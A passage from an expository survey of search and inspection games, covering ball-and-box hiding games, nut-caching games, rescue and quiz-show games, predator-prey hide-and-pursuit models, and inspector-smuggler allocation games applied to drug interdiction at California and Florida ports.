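Each formula gives the search cost the hider can guarantee by using the product weights on a particular set of placements. For V₃ he uses all six. For V₂ he never puts both balls in the box with the lowest search cost, since the searcher can then find them at a total cost of at most a + b + 2c. For V₁ he puts at least one ball in the box with the highest search cost, which leaves three placements. The search cost for that ball is a, and T₂/T₁ is the value of the game with a single ball.

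| Placement | Costs 5, 1, 1 | Costs 3, 2, 1 | Costs 1, 1, 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both in box A | 5/7 | 9/24 | 1/6 |
| A and B | 1/7 | 6/24 | 1/6 |
| A and C | 1/7 | 3/24 | 1/6 |
| Both in box B | 0 | 4/24 | 1/6 |
| B and C | 0 | 2/24 | 1/6 |
| Both in box C | 0 | 0 | 1/6 |
| Value | 73/7 ≈ 10.43 | 173/24 ≈ 7.21 | 10/3 ≈ 3.33 |

The hider loses little by choosing the wrong list. With costs 3, 2 and 1, the three formulas give 7.17, 7.21 and 7.20.

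The searcher's side is more complicated. A complete plan is a tree that specifies her next look after every result. She has 3 choices for the first box. If she finds a ball there, she can search the three boxes for the other ball in 6 orders. If she doesn't, both balls are in the other two boxes, and she has 4 ways to continue. This makes 3 × 6 × 4 = 72 trees. Some trees always open each box as often as another tree does, so only 42 differ in cost. When V₁ is the largest formula, she opens the box with the highest search cost first. For the other two formulas, Kleiner needed six different mixtures of trees for different ranges of costs. He used AI tools to develop and check the algebra showing that the probabilities in these mixtures are never negative.

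The same way of counting trees works for other sizes:

| Boxes | Balls | Placements | Search trees | Solved for all costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Yes |
| 3 | 2 | 6 | 72 | Yes |
| 3 | 3 | 10 | 1,728 | No |
| 4 | 2 | 10 | 6,912 | No |

Linear programming can still solve games of this size for any particular costs, but a formula for all costs is much harder to find. With two balls in two boxes, whether the hider uses two placements or three depends on a single threshold. With three boxes, his choice depends on two cost ratios. If the two cheaper boxes cost the same, he skips the middle list and switches directly from six placements to three when the expensive box costs about 1.9 times as much as either of them.

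With four boxes, no simple ranking of the placements seems to predict which ones the hider uses. Lidbetter and Lin computed an example with costs 100, 10, 1 and 0.99, in which the hider always puts one of his two balls in the box with cost 100. He sometimes puts the other in the box with cost 0.99, where the product of the two costs is 99, but he never puts both in the box with cost 10, where the product is 100. They conjecture that the hider always chooses each placement he uses with probability proportional to its product, and Kleiner's solution confirms this for three boxes and two balls. Which placements he uses in larger games is still unknown.

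### Buried nuts

In these games the searcher continues until she has found everything, but a squirrel that steals another's nuts has limited time and energy. In 2010 Alpern, Fokkink, op den Kelder and Lidbetter introduced caching games, in which the hider buries objects in n holes and can dig to a total depth of 1. The hider can bury several objects in the same hole, and only the depth of the deepest counts toward the limit. The searcher can dig to a total depth of h. She sees what she finds as she digs, and she wins only if she finds every object.

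Csóka and Lidbetter (2015), in *The solution to an open problem for a caching game*, illustrate the rules with two nuts and two holes. If h is less than 3/2, the hider chooses among three placements with equal probability:

- one nut at depth 1/2 in each hole
- one nut at depth 1/2 and the other at depth 1, both in the first hole
- the same in the second hole

A searcher who finds a nut halfway down one hole does not know whether the other nut is further down or in the other hole, and she cannot check both. If she finds nothing halfway down the first hole, both nuts are in the second, but she can no longer reach the bottom. She therefore wins with probability at most 1/3. She can guarantee 1/3 by guessing whether the nuts are both in the first hole, both in the second or in different holes, because if she guesses correctly she never has to dig more than a total depth of 1.

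If h is at least 3/2 but less than 2, the value is 1/2. The searcher digs to the bottom of one random hole and halfway down the other. The hider buries both nuts at the bottom of a random hole, and the searcher can reach the bottom of only one hole.

With four holes, earlier work had left two ranges of h unsolved, and Csóka and Lidbetter filled them:

| Searcher's digging depth h | Probability of finding both nuts | Source |
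|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3/2 | 1/10 | Earlier work |
| 3/2 to 5/3 | 3/20 | Earlier work |
| 5/3 to 7/4 | 1/5 | Earlier work |
| 7/4 to 9/5 | 9/40 | Csóka and Lidbetter |
| 9/5 to 11/6 | 7/30 | Csóka and Lidbetter |
| 11/6 to 2 | 1/4 | Csóka and Lidbetter |
| 2 to 11/5 | 2/5 | Earlier work |
| 11/5 to 7/3 | 9/20 | Csóka and Lidbetter |
| 7/3 to 3 | 1/2 | Earlier work |
| 3 to 4 | 3/4 | Earlier work |

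The simplest new case is h between 11/6 and 2. The hider buries both nuts at the bottom of a random hole, so the searcher wins with probability at most 1/4. She achieves 1/4 by numbering the holes at random, digging halfway down holes 1 and 2, and then finishing hole 1. Once she finds a nut, she digs for the other only as deep as it could be. For example, if the nuts are at depth 5/6 in hole 1 and 1/6 in hole 4, she may have to dig to depth 1 in hole 1, 1/2 in hole 2 and 1/6 in each of the others, a total of 11/6.

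The solutions to the other new cases are more complicated. For h between 7/4 and 9/5, the hider chooses among 40 placements, and no search wins against more than 9 of them. Csóka and Lidbetter saw no recognizable pattern in the optimal strategies and doubted that solving the game with five holes would reveal one.

Csóka (2015), in *Limit theory of discrete mathematics problems*, found a pattern by letting the number of holes grow. For two nuts, when h is a whole number no greater than (n + 1)/2, the value is

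2h² / (n(n + 1)).

The searcher digs h random holes in parallel until she finds a nut at some depth y. She then chooses h holes again, sometimes including the one where she found the nut, and digs a further 1 − y in each. She digs a total of hy + h(1 − y) = h. Dömötör Pálvölgyi later proved the corresponding formula for k nuts when h is a whole number at most n/k.

In this solution the hider draws the two depths at random from all pairs that add up to at most 1, so he usually digs less than he could. Csóka proved that when h and n/h are large enough, every optimal hider must sometimes do so. A shallow nut can help him because once the searcher finds it, she has to allow for the other being deep, and she wastes effort in every hole she tries. The result was a surprise, since a deeper nut seems harder to find, and it refuted a conjecture of Fokkink and colleagues about how the second nut is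 hidden after the searcher has found the first. For five or more holes and h between 7/3 and 17/7, Csóka had no conjecture for the value.

### When enough has to survive

Kikuta and William Ruckle introduced accumulation games in the 1990s. The hider stores material over several periods, and the searcher empties some of the hiding places in each period. The hider wins if enough material is left at the end, much as a squirrel can lose some nuts and still survive the winter.

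Even a single period is difficult. Suppose he divides his food among five places and she empties two at random. If he needs 60% of it, he should divide it equally among all five places, because three shares always survive. If he needs 65%, five equal shares always fail. Three equal shares succeed with probability 7/10, since he needs two of them to survive, while a single store succeeds with probability 6/10. If he needs 70%, a single store is better than any other equal division.

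Kikuta and Ruckle conjectured that some equal division is always optimal. Csóka worked out which numbers of places could be best and came to believe the conjecture, but he called it "accidentally true" and doubted that it has a simple proof. In one borderline case with many places, dividing the material among 29 of them succeeds with probability 0.5694, compared with 0.5707 for dividing it between two.

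### Search and rescue

In the games so far, searching takes only time or effort, but a rescuer may also be hurt. Lidbetter studied such a rescuer in 2020. *Quiz Show Games* (Yao, Lidbetter and Baykal-Gürsoy, 2026) describes the version with one target, in which she searches n locations one after another. She searches location i safely with probability α_i, and otherwise she is disabled and the search ends. The payoff is the probability that she rescues the target, for which she must also search the target's own location safely. In *A Booby Trap Game* (Lidbetter and Lin, 2024), the hidden objects are themselves the danger.

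Both players weight location i by (1 − α_i)/α_i, the odds that searching it disables her. The hider chooses his location with these weights. The searcher uses them to draw her starting point and then goes round in a circle, as in the box game. The value is

(1 − α₁α₂…α_n) / Σ (1 − α_i)/α_i.

If the searcher survives three caves with probabilities 4/5, 2/3 and 1/2, the odds against her survival are 1/4, 1/2 and 1, so the weights are 1/7, 2/7 and 4/7. She rescues the target with probability 44/105, or about 0.42, wherever he is. She enters the most dangerous cave first more than half the time. If she went from the safest cave to the most dangerous every time, she would rescue a target in the last cave with probability only 4/15. If he chose a cave uniformly at random, she would rescue him with probability 0.53 by searching in that order.

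### Prizes for failure

A drone that an enemy shoots down may already have sent back some pictures. Yao and colleagues model this as a quiz show in their July 2026 paper. A contestant chooses the order of the questions and answers question i correctly with probability α_i. If she is right, she wins that question's main prize and continues. If she is wrong, she gets its consolation prize and stops. The host distributes the prize money to minimize her expected winnings. Without consolation prizes, this is the rescue game, with the main prize money in place of the hiding probabilities.

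Nuclear inspections are another application. If inspectors find evidence of a violation, the host country expels them. A discovery therefore corresponds to a wrong answer, and its "consolation prize" may be the larger of the two.

Yao and colleagues solved the game completely when the consolation prizes are fixed and the host distributes only the main prize money. Suppose there are two questions, and the contestant has a 1/2 chance of answering each correctly. The consolation prizes are 0 and 60, and the host has 100 in main prize money. The host puts 80 on the first question and 20 on the second. The two prizes for each question then add up to 80, and she wins 60 on average in either order. She tosses a coin to choose the order. If the second consolation prize were 150, she would always answer that question first, and the host would put all 100 on the other. In general, she begins with the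 questions that have the largest consolation prizes and randomizes over the rest as the rescuer does.

If the host can also divide a single budget between main and consolation prizes, he should offer for each question only the prize he is less likely to have to pay. (One sentence in the paper reverses this, but the proof is correct.) Lisa Hellerstein and Lidbetter's 2023 algorithm then solves the game.

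In the hardest version, the total for each kind of prize is fixed and the host distributes both. Yao and colleagues found a formula that works only when the main prize money is large compared with the consolation money. With probabilities of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.9, the main prize money must be more than 5.5 times the consolation money.

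## Several looks, several inspectors and limited hiding room, 2013 to 2025

A searcher who finds her target may still have to catch it or, in a rescue, get it out. *Succession of hide-seek and pursuit-evasion at heterogeneous locations* (2014), by Gal and the insect biologist Jérôme Casas, combines search and pursuit in one game. The prey hides in one of n places, and the searcher is a predator with time to inspect k of them. If she inspects the right place, she chases the prey and catches it with a probability p_i that depends on the place. The prey wins if it escapes or is never found. The payoff is the probability of capture.

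With k = 1 this is the one-look game with n cells, because a failed chase has the same effect as a look that misses the hider. With more looks, the prey must choose between being hard to find and being hard to catch.

### Spreading out or staying in the best refuge

Let r_i be the probability that the predator inspects place i. These probabilities add up to k, and none can exceed 1. As in the one-look game, she makes the chance of capture, r_i p_i, the same in every place, which gives

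r_i = kλ/p_i, with λ = 1/Σ(1/p_i),

and a capture probability of kλ wherever the prey hides. (She can turn the r_i into actual choices of k places by the method that assigns interchangeable guards to targets.) The prey hides in place i with probability λ/p_i. Each place she inspects then gives her a chance of λ, so k places give her kλ whichever she picks, and the bounds agree.

This works only if no r_i exceeds 1. The largest r_i belongs to the best refuge, the place with the lowest capture probability p_min, so the condition is kλ ≤ p_min. If k is larger, the prey should always hide in the best refuge, where she catches it with probability at most p_min even if she always looks there. She can guarantee p_min by always inspecting the best refuge and inspecting every other place with probability at least p_min/p_i. These minimum probabilities add up to p_min/λ, which is less than k in this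 case, so she has enough looks. The value is therefore the smaller of kλ and p_min.

With the four places from the one-look game, p = (1, 1/2, 1/2, 1/4) and λ = 1/9:

| Looks | Prey uses the best refuge | Predator inspects it | Capture probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4/9 | 4/9 | 1/9 |
| 2 | 4/9 | 8/9 | 2/9 |
| 3 | always | always | 1/4 |
| 4 | always | always | 1/4 |

The second look doubles her chance of catching the prey, the third adds only 1/36, and the fourth adds nothing. If the prey kept spreading out against three looks, she would catch it with probability 1/3 instead of 1/4. If it always used the refuge against two looks, she would catch it with probability 1/4 instead of 2/9. The prey switches abruptly between these two ways of hiding at a threshold, which is 9/4 looks here. It spreads out with the same probabilities for any number of looks up to the threshold and always uses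 the refuge beyond it.

### A predator who tries again

In the game just described, a prey that escapes once is safe. Gal, Alpern and Casas (2015), in *Prey Should Hide More Randomly When Predator Attacks More Persistently*, let the predator attack again after an escape with probability β, which they call her persistence. The prey then chooses a hiding place again, and she has another k looks. The game ends when she catches the prey, gives up after an escape, or fails to find it.

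If v is the value of this game, finding the prey in place i is worth

q_i = p_i + (1 − p_i)βv

to her, because she either catches it at once or, with probability β, starts again. The game is therefore the single-round game with q_i in place of p_i. Since v appears in the q_i, it takes an equation to find it, but the equation has only one positive solution.

A second chance for the predator raises q_i most where p_i is low, so persistence makes the places more alike and the refuge loses much of its advantage. In the example with three looks, the prey should always hide in the refuge as long as β is below 2/3. If the predator never gives up after an escape, the prey should use the refuge with probability 0.29, each of the middle places with 0.25 and the worst place with 0.20. The predator then catches it with probability 0.61 instead of 0.25.

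More looks and more persistence both help the predator, but they change the prey's best strategy in opposite ways. When the predator has more looks, she is likely to find the prey anyway, so it should hide where it can escape. When she is more persistent, an escape is worth less to the prey, so it should try harder not to be found.

Gal and colleagues also considered a prey that cannot return to the place where the searcher has just found it. With p = (0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5), one look per round and a second round after any escape, the prey uses the best refuge in the first round with probability 0.331, compared with 0.355 when it can return, partly to save that refuge for later. Its risk of capture rises from 0.093 to 0.100.

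### What biologists have observed

Nobody seems to have tested these predictions directly. Gal and colleagues looked for field studies that mapped hiding places precisely enough and found none. Their best example is a caterpillar that lives inside a leaf and a parasitic wasp that tries to lay an egg in the caterpillar. The caterpillar's feeding leaves translucent spots, sometimes more than a hundred, and the wasp can sting only through these. If she narrowly misses, the caterpillar moves to a random spot, which is the best strategy in the model against a very persistent attacker. But if all the spots are about equally safe, the caterpillar should choose each one equally often against any attacker with few looks, so its behaviour is weak evidence for an effect of persistence.

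There is better evidence that persistence varies. *Predator-prey pursuit-evasion games in structurally complex environments* (Morice, Pincebourde and colleagues, 2013) describes wolf spiders attacking wood crickets on leaf litter from a forest floor. According to Gal and colleagues, a spider on leaf litter almost never chased a cricket again after it escaped, unlike a spider on a flat surface. This supports the idea that β depends on the terrain, but not the prediction about where prey should hide.

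Other animals become less predictable in other ways. Cockroaches flee in more varied directions under persistent attack. Lizards and grasshoppers change their tactics when approached repeatedly, for example by moving to better cover. In those experiments, however, people played the predator and nobody mapped the hiding places.

### A limited number of looks in all

A predator who gets k new looks after every escape can search as much in every round as in the first. Clémençon, Alpern and colleagues (2023), in *Counter-intuitive prey strategies against predators with finite budget in a search game*, instead gave her m looks in total for all rounds. The order of her search then matters, because if she finds the prey early and it escapes, she has more looks left for the next round.

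Suppose there are two places, with capture probabilities 0.4 and 0.5, and the searcher has at least two looks left. She is certain to find the prey by her second look, so the order in which she searches affects only how many looks remain if it escapes. The prey can make her indifferent to the order by being equally likely to be found in and escape from each place. This requires 0.6h₁ = 0.5h₂, so it hides in place 1, the better refuge, with probability h₁ = 5/11 and in place 2 with probability h₂ = 6/11.

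The prey prefers the place where it is easier to catch because the searcher usually looks first in the better refuge (with probability 0.86 if she has two looks). Finding a prey in the other place then takes her an extra look, so the prey can survive because she runs out of looks as well as by escaping.

If the refuges differ enough, the prey always uses the better one when she has at least two looks. With capture probabilities b at the better refuge and c at the worse, this happens if c is greater than 2b − b². That threshold equals 1 − (1 − b)², the probability that at least one of two chases at the better refuge succeeds. In the worse refuge the prey uses up two looks and faces only one chase, but under this condition that chase is more likely to end in capture than two chases at the better refuge.

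Clémençon and colleagues conclude that the quality of the best refuge matters more than the number of places. For example, a predator with five looks catches the prey with probability 0.66 when there are two places, with capture probabilities 0.2 and 0.8. Adding a third place with capture probability 0.8 lowers the predator's chance only to 0.65, whereas reducing the best refuge's capture probability from 0.2 to 0.1 lowers it to 0.40. The prey uses the other places only when the predator is down to her last look, so adding more of them hardly helps.

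### Places that take longer to inspect

Alpern and Lee (2018) returned to a single round in *A Normal Form Game Model of Search and Pursuit* but gave each place its own inspection time. The predator chooses which places to inspect within a total time k.

Suppose five places take 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 hours to inspect, with capture probabilities 0.5, 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. In five hours the searcher can inspect place 5 alone, places 4 and 1, or places 3 and 2. The prey never uses places 1 and 2, since they are quick to inspect and she catches it there more easily. She can inspect only one of the other three, so the prey hides in places 3, 4 and 5 with probabilities 2/11, 3/11 and 6/11, which are proportional to 1/p_i, where p_i is the capture probability at place i. She catches it with probability 3/55, or about 0.055.

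If the searcher has ten hours or more, the prey always hides in place 5, and the value is 0.1. The prey's choice does not narrow steadily as the search time increases towards ten hours. Against eight hours it uses only places 4 and 5, but with nine hours the searcher can inspect both in one search, so the prey has to use places 2 and 3 as well.

Alpern and Lee also solved the game with many hiding places of only two kinds, such as small rooms and parking areas. The hider sets his probabilities so that an hour of searching has the same chance of finding him in either kind of place. These probabilities do not depend on how much time the searcher has, as long as it is short enough that she could spend it all on either kind.

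### Several objects and limited room

A smuggler may have several things to hide, and a hiding place may have room for only some of them. McCann and Dahan's *Inspection Games with Incomplete Information and Heterogeneous Resources* (2025) builds on two earlier extensions of the Gal–Casas game. In 2018 Dziubiński and Roy let the hider distribute several identical objects while the inspector opens several boxes. In 2024 Bahamondes and Dahan gave each place a capacity, the largest number of objects it can hold. In their model, several identical inspectors visit different places, and an inspector detects each object in a place with a probability that depends on the place.

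Limited room can change the solution considerably, as the four places with p = (1, 1/2, 1/2, 1/4) show. Suppose each place has room for one object and the payoff is the expected number of objects found. With two objects and two looks, the solution still follows the old pattern. The hider uses place i with probability 2λ/p_i, the searcher inspects it with the same probability, and she finds 4λ = 4/9 objects on average.

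With three objects, the same rule would require the hider to use the best refuge with probability 12/9, which is impossible. Instead he always puts one object there, the most it can hold, and spreads the other two over the three remaining places, which he uses with probabilities 2/5, 4/5 and 4/5. A look in any of these three finds 0.4 objects on average, while a look in the refuge finds only 0.25. A searcher with one or two looks therefore never inspects the refuge, although she inspected it more often than any other place when there was only one object.

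### Inspectors and contraband of different quality

In McCann and Dahan's game, the inspectors differ in detection ability and the hidden items differ in value. Each place has a limited capacity for items and can receive at most one inspector. An inspector with detection rate d finds each item in her place with probability d, whichever place it is. The payoff is the expected total value of the items found. Each side knows its own inspectors or items but has only a probability distribution over the other side's.

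Their example has five places with room for 5, 4, 4, 2 and 1 items. The smuggler has 16 items: three worth 1, four worth 4, five worth 9, two worth 10 and two worth 12. The agency has four inspectors, with detection rates of 0.9, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.55, so one place has no inspector. For now, suppose both sides know all this.

The smuggler wants his valuable items where detection is least likely. Small places suit him because they hold little in total and attract the weaker inspectors. He could start by sorting the items from least to most valuable and filling the places from largest to smallest, which gives total values of 11, 26, 37, 22 and 12 in the five places. The best inspector would then search place 3, so the smuggler has to even out some of these totals.

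To find out which ones, McCann and Dahan's method first computes the average total for the first place, the first two places, the first three and so on, which gives 11, 18.5, 24.67, 24 and 21.6. The average is highest for the first three places, so they form the first zone, with a target of 24.67 each. Repeating the calculation with the remaining places puts place 4 in a zone of its own, with a target of 22, and place 5 in another, with a target of 12. The targets always fall from one zone to the next.

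In the second step, the smuggler reaches the targets by swapping items within a zone. Place 1 holds too little and place 2 slightly too much, so he sometimes exchanges all four items in place 2 for four items from place 1, worth 7 in total. In the same way, he sometimes exchanges the contents of place 3 for those four items. The probabilities of the swaps are just large enough to meet the targets:

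| Plan | Probability | Place 1 | Place 2 | Place 3 | Place 4 | Place 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No swap | 0.519 | 11 | 26 | 37 | 22 | 12 |
| Swap between places 1 and 2 | 0.070 | 30 | 7 | 37 | 22 | 12 |
| Swap between places 1 and 3 | 0.411 | 41 | 26 | 7 | 22 | 12 |
| Average value | | 24.67 | 24.67 | 24.67 | 22 | 12 |
| Chance of detection | | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.55 | 0 |

The third step assigns the inspectors. The best three rotate through the first zone, each spending a third of the time in each of its places. The fourth always goes to place 4, and nobody inspects place 5. The last row shows the resulting detection probabilities.

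Neither side can now do better. The agency has its best inspectors where the average value is highest, and their arrangement within the first zone does not matter. The smuggler has his most valuable item where nobody looks, the next two where detection is second least likely, and the other 13 in the first zone, where their positions do not matter to him. On average the inspectors find items worth 73.8 out of a total of 108.

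In the general method, the smuggler mixes at most as many plans as the number of places plus the number of possible smuggler types, and the agency mixes at most as many as the number of places. McCann and Dahan describe a linear program over all possible plans as impractical even for very small games.

### Why the smuggler need not know the inspectors

The first two steps use only the capacities and the values of the items. The smuggler can therefore play optimally without knowing how many inspectors there are or how good they are.

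The smuggler's plan works against any set of inspectors because it makes the average values equal within each zone and lower in each later zone. Whatever the detection rates, the agency does best to send its best inspectors to the first zone, the next best to the second and so on. If it rotates them within the zones, the chance of detection never rises from one zone to the next, which is all the plan requires. Better inspectors find more, but the smuggler still has no reason to move anything, so the agency gains nothing by keeping their quality secret.

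This depends on the assumption that an inspector is equally good everywhere. In the Gal–Casas game, each hiding place has its own capture probability, and the prey cannot choose well without knowing these probabilities. As a future extension, McCann and Dahan suggest letting the detection rate depend on the kind of contraband. For example, if dogs detected one drug much better than another, the smuggler might well want to know whether the agency had dogs.

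The agency, by contrast, can gain from knowing the smuggler's stock. Suppose one inspector who never misses anything can visit one of two places, the first with room for two items and the second with room for one. The smuggler is equally likely to have three items worth 2 each or a single item worth 6. If she knows he has three items, she goes to the larger place and finds 4. If she knows he has one, she can do no better than choose a place by tossing a coin, and she finds 3 on average. Her average with this knowledge is 3.5.

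Without it she can guarantee only 3, by tossing a coin every time. A smuggler with a single item can hold her to this by putting it in the smaller place with probability 2/3. Each place then contains 3 on average across the two possible stocks. McCann and Dahan's method generalizes this by requiring only the averages over all possible stocks to meet the targets.

### Drugs in containers

McCann and Dahan applied the model to ten ports in California and eight in Florida. An agency has $1 million a year to hire inspection teams, at most one per port, and a drug cartel distributes its shipments among the ports each week. The cartel's plan does not depend on the teams, so the agency can calculate in advance what each team would find in each zone. Choosing the teams is then a knapsack problem, like packing the most valuable load within a weight limit.

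They estimated that the agency would seize drugs worth an additional $20.04 million a year in California, and $7.38 million in Florida, if it went from complete uncertainty about the cartel's cargo to knowing it exactly. These figures are averages over many simulated beliefs, and they rest on several assumptions:

- **Room.** The researchers assumed that 15% of incoming containers come from regions under cartel control, that the cartel can use 30% of these, and that each holds up to 10 kg. Long Beach, with about 38,000 containers a week, then has room for about 17 tonnes.
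- **Cargo.** Each week's shipment resembles the average week of one of the six years from 2017 to 2022. The researchers estimated those years' imports from seizures and a 10% interdiction rate, and gave each state a share in proportion to its container traffic.
- **Value.** A kilogram of each drug counts at its selling price, so fentanyl, for example, has no extra weight for the deaths it causes.
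- **Detection.** A team can inspect at most 3.8% of a port's containers a week. Even the most accurate team, with German shepherds that detect 86.8% of drugs, therefore finds only about 3.3% of what passes through.

The estimate is the value of perfect intelligence in a model where the cartel also plays optimally. No agency has tried the schedules. The estimate depends heavily on the 10% interdiction rate. If the true rate were 20%, estimated imports would be half as large, and the gain from intelligence would be smaller too.

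The gain also depends on the starting level of uncertainty. In California, reducing a standard measure of uncertainty from 1 to 0.9 makes almost no difference, while reducing it from 0.4 to 0.3 helps considerably, so a small amount of intelligence may be of little use.

The choice of inspection teams depends on how concentrated port traffic is and how much the agency knows about the cargo. California's two largest ports handle 75.8% of the state's traffic, so an agency that knows little about the cargo should hire a few accurate teams for the largest ports. In Florida the two largest handle only 40.9%, so such an agency should hire more teams of lower quality. With better information, the California agency should instead spread out to smaller ports that may receive valuable shipments, and the Florida agency should concentrate on fewer ports with better teams.

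### Limits on each site and in total

The 3.8% cap in the port study limits how thoroughly a team can inspect any one port, whatever the agency's budget. Deutsch, Golany and colleagues (2013) studied such limits in *Inspection Games with Local and Global Allocation Bounds*. In their game, which need not be zero-sum, an inspector divides a total effort among several sites, each with its own upper limit, and an inspectee violates the rules at most at one site. They found formulas for all the equilibria.

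The inspectee's gain at a site falls in proportion to the inspector's effort there. As in the guarding of targets, the inspector first covers the site that most tempts the inspectee and adds others as they become equally tempting. The inspectee randomizes over the same sites so that the inspector is indifferent about where to put more effort. The inspector does not commit to a plan in advance.

Suppose there are two sites, and effort is the probability of an inspection. The inspectee gains 2 from an undetected violation at site 1 and 1 at site 2, and he loses 2 if the inspector catches him at either. The inspector loses 1 from an undetected violation at site 1 and 5 at site 2, and she loses nothing from a detected one. The last column shows her loss if she cannot inspect site 1 with a probability above 0.4.

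| Total effort | Inspectee's choice without the limit | Inspector's loss without the limit | Inspector's loss with the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | Always site 1 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 0.3 | Site 1 (5/6) or site 2 (1/6) | 1.42 | 1.42 |
| 0.7 | Site 1 (5/6) or site 2 (1/6) | 1.08 | 0.60 |
| 0.9 | No violation | 0 | 0.60 |

More effort can hurt the inspector. When her total effort is 0.2, she puts it all into site 1, and the violator still violates there, where the damage is small. When it is above 0.25, he no longer prefers site 1 to site 2, so he sometimes violates at site 2, where the damage is much greater. She would be better off if she could promise to leave the extra effort unused, but if he believed her and always violated at site 1, she would want to use it there.

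Deutsch and colleagues compare this to Braess's paradox, in which a new road can make everyone's journey longer. The effect disappears once the inspector has enough effort to make violation unprofitable everywhere, which takes a total of 0.83 in the example.

A limit on how often she can inspect a single site can prevent her from reaching that point. If she can inspect site 1 with a probability of at most 0.4, the inspectee can always gain 2 − 4 × 0.4 = 0.4 there. Once her total across the sites exceeds 0.6, she can make site 2 less attractive than site 1, so he always violates at site 1 and further effort does not reduce his gain.

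But the limit can help her. With a total of 0.7, it reduces her loss from 1.08 to 0.60 because it keeps site 1 attractive enough to draw him away from the site where he would do more damage.
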